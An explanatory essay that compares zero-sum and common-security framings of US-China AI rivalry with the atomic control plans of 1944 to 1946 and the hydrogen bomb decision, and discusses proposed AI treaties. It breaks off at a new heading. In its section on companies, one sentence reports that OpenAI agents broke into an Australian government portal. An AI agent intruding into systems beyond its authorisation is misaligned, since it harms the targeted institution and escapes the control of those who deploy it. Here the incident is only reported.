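# Zero-sum and common-security approaches to AI competition between great powers, compared with atomic weapons and satellites in the 1940s and 1950s

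## What zero-sum and common security mean, and who is competing over AI

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and spoke of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, Trump's administration had tightened its limits on China's access to the best AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train their models, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

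The meeting and the chip rule reflect two views of competition over AI. Some officials and scholars treat advanced AI as a race that one side must win, while others treat it as a danger that rivals can only escape together. Both camps argue from history, above all from the atomic bomb after 1944 and the satellite after 1955. Both also use terms that political scientists developed during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. These terms have fairly exact meanings, and much of the dispute over AI is about which of them fits.

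### Zero-sum and mixed-motive contests

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off. Chess is the usual example. In a mixed-motive contest, the rivals have some opposed interests and some shared ones, such as avoiding a disaster that would hurt both. A union and an employer, for example, want different wages, but both want the factory to stay open. Rivals can negotiate over shared interests, but in a zero-sum contest an offer from a rival is either a trick or a mistake, since any deal that helps one side hurts the other.

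Almost no rivalry between states is strictly zero-sum. Competition over AI isn't either, because the rivals share an interest in preventing some harms, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI, which would spread across borders. People who call AI competition zero-sum usually use the term more loosely, to mean that the rivals' shared interests are small compared with what the winner gains.

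Two simple models show how states with shared interests can still end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took one of them, the stag hunt, from Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. They will eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Since every hunter prefers stag, the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. Similarly, each state would most like everyone to disarm and would least like to be disarmed while its neighbours are armed. According to Jervis, a hunter may fear that another will misunderstand the situation, lose his self-control when he sees a rabbit, or doubt a third hunter. Voicing these fears makes them worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt the speaker.

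The prisoner's dilemma is harsher because each side's first choice is to arm while the other holds back. Arming brings an advantage if the rival holds back and wards off defeat if the rival arms, so each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Both arm, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Trust doesn't solve the problem, since a state that felt certain of its rival's restraint would still arm. But Jervis notes that when the same rivals play repeatedly without a known end, arming stops being the only rational choice, and each can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now.

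A government that thinks it is in a stag hunt should look for ways to reassure its rival and verify what the rival is doing, while one in a prisoner's dilemma needs to make cheating less rewarding. Governments can easily misjudge which game they are in. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

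Jervis thought the strongest pressure on states to arm was the harm they would suffer if they held back and their rival did not. A state that can survive being exploited in this way can wait to see what its rival does. He gives the American argument over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while its advocates thought that would be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement over AI is likewise about how bad it would be to come second.

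### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz gave this trap its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack by the others and so gathers power, even if none of them is greedy or hostile. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep gathering power, in what Herz called a "vicious circle".

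Jervis put the point more narrowly, writing that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Private citizens can mostly protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

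Jervis's main contribution was to explain how the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening anybody. The second is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own, the rival responds with a still smaller one, and the arms race dies down. When attack has the advantage, whoever strikes first in a crisis gains, so even a state that wants only to be left alone may attack. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations.

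| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety have to behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but rivals may find policies that keep both safe. |
| **Defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. A state that arms for attack gives warning. | Doubly stable. |

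Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the facts. Before the First World War, most European governments thought that attack had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defence. According to Jervis, Europe in 1914 would have been in the safest box of the table if its leaders had understood their own technology.

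With nuclear weapons, "offensive" and "defensive" reverse their ordinary meanings. Defending a country's cities against missiles counts as offensive, because that country could then strike without fearing retaliation. Submarine-launched missiles count as defensive. Those of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use against the other side's submarines, which an attacker would first have to find. Each superpower could therefore add more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Jervis admitted a weakness in this argument, which is that rivals may still treat the number of missiles as a sign of will, and the number then matters because people think it does.

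Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them, and no one can tell from the outside of a data centre what its owner is training inside. It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ between, for instance, computer intrusion and biological weapons. If AI favours attack in a field that matters, the top left box applies there.

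### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco, a realist, raised a different obstacle in 1988. Realists hold that states must look after themselves because no higher authority will protect them. Grieco argued that even when neither side would cheat, a state may refuse a deal that benefits both if the other side would gain more, because that partner could later become an enemy and use the advantage against it. Such a state cares about its relative gains, or how much it gets compared with its rival. For example, the seller and the buyer both profit from chip exports, so a ban makes sense only to a government that cares about the gap between their gains.

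Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that the relative-gains argument applies less widely than its users suppose. He agreed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less if their situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors. In 1991, Robert Powell traced the concern to the threat of war. In his model, states ultimately care only about their own welfare, but a rival's larger share matters if the rival can use it to attack successfully. When war would be so harmful that no state would use this advantage, cooperation becomes possible again.

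Neither reply refutes Grieco's argument in the case of AI. Snidal granted Grieco's point for contests between two states, which would cover AI if the contest is essentially between the United States and China. Powell's answer depends on whether a lead in AI could bring a military advantage large enough to use against a rival with nuclear weapons, and nobody yet knows whether it could. Someone who thinks it could will consider relative gains decisive, but there is much less reason for someone who thinks it couldn't to do so.

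### Arms control and common security

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gave the standard definition of arms control as every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament is only one form of arms control. A telephone line between two capitals also qualifies, and so might an understanding that both sides will build missiles that can survive a surprise attack, since a country with such missiles has less reason to fire them early.

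The idea makes sense only if war is a mixed-motive contest. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this premise from Schelling. They credit arms control with curbing missile defences, reducing the number of warheads on each missile and eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapons. They are less sure that it is time to limit AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. For now, they point to confidence-building measures, which lower risk through openness and cooperation without requiring agreed limits.

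The term "common security" dates from a period when arms control had stalled. In September 1980 the Swedish politician Olof Palme and colleagues began work as the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, soon known as the Palme Commission. Its members, five of whom had led their countries, came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact, neutral states and the developing world, and served in a personal capacity. They adopted their report, *Common Security*, in April 1982. According to SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the report introduced a new term into the debate. Egon Bahr, a West German member of the commission, later claimed to have invented the term.

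Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, argued to the United Nations General Assembly in June that no quantity of nuclear weapons protects a country from nuclear attack. Each side's survival therefore depends on what the other does, and opponents "can survive only together". He concluded that states should stop seeking superiority and accept parity. Only the parties themselves can say what parity consists of, so accepting it commits a state to negotiate. He also concluded that negotiations must continue regardless of quarrels elsewhere, because they are not a reward for an adversary's good behaviour. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asian and Pacific security terms, lists the report's six principles, which include every nation's right to security and the rule that military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes.

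The two doctrines differ on deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate. Schelling and Halperin wanted to make deterrence more stable, while the Palme Commission wanted to replace it because it believed no one could make it foolproof. Collins (2024), in *Common Security and Arms Control*, adds that a stable balance of threats gives neither side a reason to abandon it, and that the balance does not last anyway because each side replaces worn-out weapons with better ones. In the short run, the two programmes look similar. The commission asked for bans on nuclear tests and chemical weapons and for a zone in Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons, all of which an orthodox arms controller could have supported. Collins reports that Bahr himself did not think common security could replace deterrence in one step.

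Realists object that common security assumes a trust that rivals do not have. A promise to forgo superiority is only as reliable as the government that makes it, and Jervis observes that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors. The commission answered, in a passage of its report that Collins quotes, that even ideological and political opponents have "a shared interest in survival", which a government can recognize without trusting its enemy.

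I think most readers will find this a good answer to half of the objection.

Common security explains why both sides would want restraint, but in the stag hunt every hunter wants the stag and the hunt can still fail. Each side therefore also needs a way to check on the other, and the commission's plan for a zone in Europe included on-site inspections at short notice. Collins notes that this is difficult because openness builds confidence, while security often calls for secrecy.

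The case for common security rests on the threat of a disaster that would harm both sides. Even in 1982, Palme had to spend part of his speech denying that anyone could limit or win a nuclear war. There is far less evidence that an AI disaster would harm both sides, and nobody has seen one on the scale of Hiroshima. A government that expects the harm to fall mainly on its rival, or expects none, lacks this shared interest.

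### Who competes, and with what

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers. They compete to build frontier models, which are the most generally capable models at the time or close to it. Building these models takes compute (the computing power of specialised chips in data centres), electricity to run it, and skilled researchers, and the two countries compete for these too. Other countries matter as suppliers, customers and hosts. The November chip rule, for example, covers data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand because Chinese companies use them.

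Armed forces also buy AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, and command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out strikes. The American military plans to use AI to sort incoming information for commanders, under a strategy that extends to nuclear command and communications.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies are driving the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals, and they may give national interests less weight than a government would. A government that promises restraint must also be able to impose it on companies that made no such promise. Companies can also cause international incidents that no government ordered. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos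 EUA* reported that agents of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had broken into an Australian government portal.

"Common security" is an analytical idea with a definite content, but Chinese officials also use the phrase for their own foreign policy. A speech that contains it is not evidence that the speaker's government has given up seeking superiority or would let others inspect its work, as Palme's doctrine would require. "Superintelligence" also has two meanings. Researchers use it for an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, but Trump and his officials, as Rediff notes, use it for AI in general. An American statement about controlling "super intelligence" may therefore concern something as ordinary as the software in a drone.

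## The plan to put atomic energy under international control, 1944 to 1946, and proposals to do the same for AI

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, an adviser to the Anglo-American bomb project, argued for common security between nuclear rivals before nuclear weapons existed. He met the British prime minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over the control of atomic energy. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and a "guarantee of common security". The Palme Commission turned the phrase "common security" into a doctrine almost forty years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr did not say how control would work. He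 left out stages, verification, raw materials and the fate of existing plants.

Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. In a note they initialled there, they rejected any international agreement on the bomb, decided to keep the project secret and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the main effect of the secrecy was that Stalin learned about it from them rather than from his allies.

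Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, tried again on 11 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. He advised President Harry Truman to approach Moscow directly, once Britain had agreed, rather than work through a large international assembly. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to lock away its existing bombs if all three promised not to use any without joint consent. Stimson warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. He said little about how the three countries would check each other's compliance.

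Truman chose to work through the United Nations General Assembly. In November 1945 he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that the bomb was more destructive than anything known before, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. They proposed a UN commission. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he came to support cooperation after finding that it didn't. Stalin agreed to the commission in December, and on 24 January 1946 the assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

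### How international ownership would have worked

The Americans now needed a plan to bring to the commission. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and the committee passed most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. After seven weeks of work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

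The consultants first considered the obvious approach of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, but they gave it up. Their first reason, a technical one, was that much of the process is the same for making power station fuel and bomb explosive, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and know as much as the people running it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors.

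The consultants thought the human problems were worse. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. Americans would hate this as much as anyone. Few good scientists would want a job auditing other people and looking for bad faith, and an agency staffed by mediocre ones would soon fall behind the technology it was supposed to police. The consultants also argued that suspicion is itself a reason to cheat, because a country that fears its neighbour has a secret programme will want one of its own. Herz named this problem the security dilemma four years later.

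International control seemed feasible because atomic energy depends on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits of uranium are rare. Thorium can help make explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start from. Whoever controlled these two metals would therefore control the production of atomic energy.

The consultants divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones because they did not want an international agency to run all of them. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon.

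The consultants considered small research reactors and the medical and scientific use of radioactive tracers safe. They saw larger power reactors as a borderline case and allowed them if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with a substance that made it useless for bombs until that substance was removed. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Under this rule, about half of all atomic power could be left to nations and companies.

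A new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and operate everything the plan classed as dangerous. It would mine and refine the world's uranium, run the plants that made plutonium and uranium-235, and lease denatured fuel to licensed users. It would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives, so that no government knew more than the Authority.

Ownership by the Authority would make violations easy to recognise. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must follow the ore to find out where it goes. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called this a "red light". In the terms of Jervis's table, their plan would make preparations for attack look different from peaceful activity, so that other states would get a warning.

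The consultants admitted that no guard the United Nations could post would stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its own territory. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one government seized those within its reach, its rivals could seize others. This balance was meant to ease the fear of being the only one to hold back, which Jervis saw as the strongest pressure to arm. It had an obvious drawback for Americans, since the Authority would have to build plutonium plants in countries that had none.

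The consultants were some of the best-informed people in the world, but they misjudged a technical fact central to this design. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work in the way the consultants believed, so much of the power industry they had called safe was not. The error is less damaging to the plan than it sounds, because the consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change and wanted an agency with the expertise to redraw it.

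### Baruch, Gromyko and the order of steps

The consultants said little about the move from an American monopoly to international ownership. They regarded the schedule as a matter for diplomats, because it would affect whether other nations accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work once accepted. They did want the Authority to take control of raw materials first. Acheson's committee added that the United States could go on making bombs until some later, unspecified stage. Scientific information would also be released in stages, and the committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year programme. If the plan collapsed along the way, the plants would still be on American soil.

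Truman put Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, in charge of the diplomacy, and Baruch presented his own version of the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperative security measures instead of quick punishment. Baruch also made explicit that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the control system was working.

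Sources disagree about how much Baruch changed the Authority itself. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he handed mining and refining to private industry, while the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes an authority that would own and control all uranium mining. Baruch's speech gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium but left the exact form of control for later, which may explain the disagreement.

The plan's first practical step was a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union. Stalin would have had to let foreign geologists into a closed country and reveal where its uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the early stages having lost almost nothing.

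Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. All states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement. The veto would stay, and each state would punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have given anything up at the start.

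Officials had gone back and forth on the order of steps for months. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, proposed a strict sequence in November 1945, and a State Department group loosened it in December.

| Plan | First step | When the United States gives up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | A UN agency spreads scientific knowledge, and scientists get free access to basic research | At the end, after inspection has begun |
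| State Department, December 1945 | The same, but a new stage may begin before the last is complete | Within the same looser sequence |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | The Authority takes control of raw materials | At a stage left to negotiation |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A survey of uranium, including Soviet deposits | After control is working |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | A ban on making and using bombs | Within three months |

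Baruch's main dispute with the Soviets was over the veto, which was probably the wrong thing to fight about. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that removing the veto had little strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power building bombs was the threat of war, and the United States could make that threat without a vote. The Soviets still had reason to care, because they were usually outvoted at the United Nations and Baruch was asking them to let a majority friendly to the United States authorise an attack on them.

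Neither government slowed its atomic weapons work during the negotiations. Less than two weeks after Gromyko's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December the commission voted to send a report based on Baruch's plan to the Security Council, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block it there, which effectively ended the plan. The consultants had expected the American monopoly to be much weaker in five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they wrote.

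### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. Historians have argued about which mattered most, partly because they have worked from different archives.

One explanation for the plan's failure is that the American terms were at fault. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, the history that Zaidi and Dafoe rely on most, and a 1982 article by Larry Gerber both draw mainly on American records. Gerber set Baruch's plan within a larger American effort to shape the postwar world. The documents strongly support this view. The Soviets would have had to open their territory first and then trust the Americans to disarm years later. But before Baruch, Acheson's committee had also reserved the United States' right to keep making bombs during the transition, so a more tactful negotiator would have had much the same offer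 to make.

The second explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered. David Holloway based *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) on Soviet documents, memoirs and interviews. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before the Baruch Plan became public, Stalin's government set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to run a crash programme. Holloway doubted that Stalin would have changed his mind if Roosevelt had told him about the bomb earlier.

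This is strong evidence of what Stalin wanted in the circumstances he faced, but weaker evidence of what he would have done with a better offer. A state that expects its rival to keep the bomb will build one in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the crash programme is consistent with both. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who used sources from both countries, for the judgement that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's plan, and proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have done far less work on the Soviet side.

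Craig and Radchenko also give particular weight to spying. In February 1946, while the consultants were still writing, news broke of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets in Canada. Within weeks, the Soviets had missed a deadline to withdraw from Iran and Churchill had given his "iron curtain" speech. After that, an American president would have found it hard to justify a proposal to share atomic knowledge with Moscow. The dates fit this account well, but they are not enough to separate the effect of the spying from that of the other setbacks in the same weeks.

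Domestic politics also helps to explain the form of the American offer, though it explains less about why the Soviets refused it. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch changed the plan partly to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and partly to protect private companies. Congress was also unwilling to share atomic information. In August 1946, while the talks were still going on, Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that restricted the exchange of this information even with Britain.

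Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the summer of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement, and that both sides were negotiating for propaganda. The failure of the talks therefore does not show that the contest was zero-sum, since both countries knew they would suffer in an atomic war, or that a sincere offer would have worked, since neither government ever tested Bohr's idea or Stimson's. It shows most clearly that nobody had solved the problem of the transition. The consultants had a plausible account of how two rivals could live under international ownership, but nobody found an order of steps for getting there that did not require one side to expose itself first.

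### Proposals to halt AI by treaty

Several groups now want something as ambitious for AI. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an executive council. The coalition would halt the development of more capable AI until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

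The draft would ban the dangerous activities, so nobody would own them. It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues give estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so developers had already passed the upper limit in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

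The AI proposal would control specialised chips rather than uranium. These chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Coalition governments would find the existing chips, track new ones and move nearly all of them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, no one could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place.

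This rule works like the consultants' red light, because an unregistered cluster of chips would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it. But the chips inside registered data centres would still belong to companies and states, and an inspector would have to tell whether they were running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. That means judging the purpose of a lawful activity in national hands, which the consultants of 1946 said no inspectorate could do reliably. The later section on verification covers how an inspector might do it with chips.

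The draft would also restrict research, an approach the consultants thought hopeless. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but consider it unavoidable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval. Sudden advances would make the problem worse. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed sevenfold by itself. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring data centres would not detect it.

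To enforce the research ban, governments would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this would be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The consultants had listed this kind of tracking of scientists among the reasons why inspection would sour relations. They also wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research, because people who stop working on a technology soon lose the ability to recognise new dangers in it. That concern applies to the MIRI draft, which has a technical body to coordinate the checks but forbids the research that would keep it expert.

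Deciding who goes first is easier than it was in 1946, because neither country has to hand over a stockpile and both would stop at once. The gap between them is also smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Both sides could still make milder versions of their 1946 objections. Chinese officials could object that a freeze leaves the Americans with the better models, much as Baruch's terms left them with the bombs. Americans could object to giving up a lead they might otherwise extend, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback.

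These proposals would begin with transparency and confidence-building and leave the full agreement for later. This is politically sensible, but it brings back the problem of the transition, because countries would have to disclose information before the full agreement was in place. Any workable version has to locate the chips early, and a government that reports all its data centres shows its rival where they are, which is the same reason Stalin had to refuse a survey of his uranium.

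The draft's approach to punishment is closer to Baruch's. Coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt a project by other means. This might work against a small country, but if the violator is China or the United States, the executive council can threaten it only with the power of the other, whatever voting rule the council uses.

### Getting out again

An agreement to halt something also needs rules for ending the halt. Finke (2026) discusses such rules in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026. He assumes a limit on training computation like the one in the MIRI draft, signed by China and the members of NATO. He also assumes, pessimistically, that some countries stay outside the agreement and that no signatory can physically stop another from cheating. Signatories comply mostly because a violation would damage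 their reputations.

Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them defines a success that would end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. An AI treaty can't easily follow them, because its supporters present it as a pause and companies will press for the benefits they are missing.

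He judges possible conditions by how well they track the real danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily states can verify them, and whether they have precedents, in that order of importance. A simple expiry date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly. The date could arrive with the risk unchanged, and developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them. He recommends combining the two. The limits would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for raising them. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

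He suggests that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to match the leaders and started building a data centre, a signatory that gave notice at once could stay ahead, because the fastest construction so far took about four months. This is a much better answer than Baruch's to a state that fears being trapped in a bad bargain, but it also weakens the bargain. A signatory that knows its rival can leave and be training again within months has a reason to keep its own chips, sites and engineers ready, and the rival will notice. The 1946 consultants handled the same risk by making sure that a breakdown would leave nobody far ahead.

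It would be harder to keep states in balance after an AI treaty collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's strength once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified such a plateau for AI. Two states that had each seized plutonium plants would soon deter each other, but two states leaving an AI treaty might not if a lead of a few months gave a large advantage. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, which is reassuring only if a lead of that size would give little advantage.

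Other advocates have adopted Baruch's name but not the institutions he proposed. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small group of ten non-governmental organisations that he convened in July 2024. It wants Trump and Xi to sponsor a treaty to prevent superintelligence and serious misuse, and to reduce the concentration of power and wealth. It spends most of its effort trying to persuade people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. Guerreschi lists well-known figures who have mentioned the Baruch Plan as a model, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but says they don't belong to his coalition.

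His public appeal doesn't describe an agency that would own or halt anything, or say what steps would be taken in what order. He expects Trump to like the idea of finishing what Truman started, and notes that Baruch gave his speech on the day Trump was born. That might get a summit, but Truman's plan also had a president behind it, as well as the support of many prominent scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe say the plan got a wide hearing because of these scientists, fear of the bomb, and a terrible war that had just made people willing to try new institutions. The plan failed because of disagreement over who would give up what, and when, a question the coalition has yet to address.

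The blogger Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It suggests that an agency with a narrow enforcement role may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, provides some evidence for this. It inspects nuclear plants that it does not own, and governments that would never have handed their plants to Baruch's Authority have let its inspectors in. The consultants were too pessimistic about getting states to accept inspection. It is unclear whether they were also wrong about how much safety inspection can provide, because the agency has never been in charge of taking bombs away from the great powers.

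## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1952, and calls to stop before superintelligence

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout over the Pacific a few days later, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Officials in Washington now had to decide whether to build only more atomic bombs or also to attempt a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would heat light atoms until they fused. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons, wrote in a memorandum that a Super would obliterate 100 or more square miles (U.S. State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

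### The scientists' advice and Truman's decision

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. No member was willing to endorse one (General Advisory Committee, 1949). In the same report, dated 30 October, they urged the commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not object to nuclear weapons as such.

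The committee objected to the Super because its power had no upper limit. Once designers had learned to ignite it, they could make it more powerful by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The committee expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, which no one could use without killing vast numbers of civilians. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but noted that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

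The eight members present disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used theirs. They also argued that the United States would set an example by holding back.

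Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to declare that it was wrong to start a programme to build it, and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country's test from outside that country. Fermi told a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", according to the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

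Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, arguing that the country could not tolerate a Soviet Super without an American one. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, told his aide Gordon Arneson that he could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for a few minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Arneson's later account, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that the United States therefore had no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

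Acheson's objection is strong against the majority, who proposed to lead by example, but much weaker against Fermi and Rabi, who wanted to ask for a promise in return. Nobody proposed their pledge to Moscow before Truman decided.

### The proposal to ban the test

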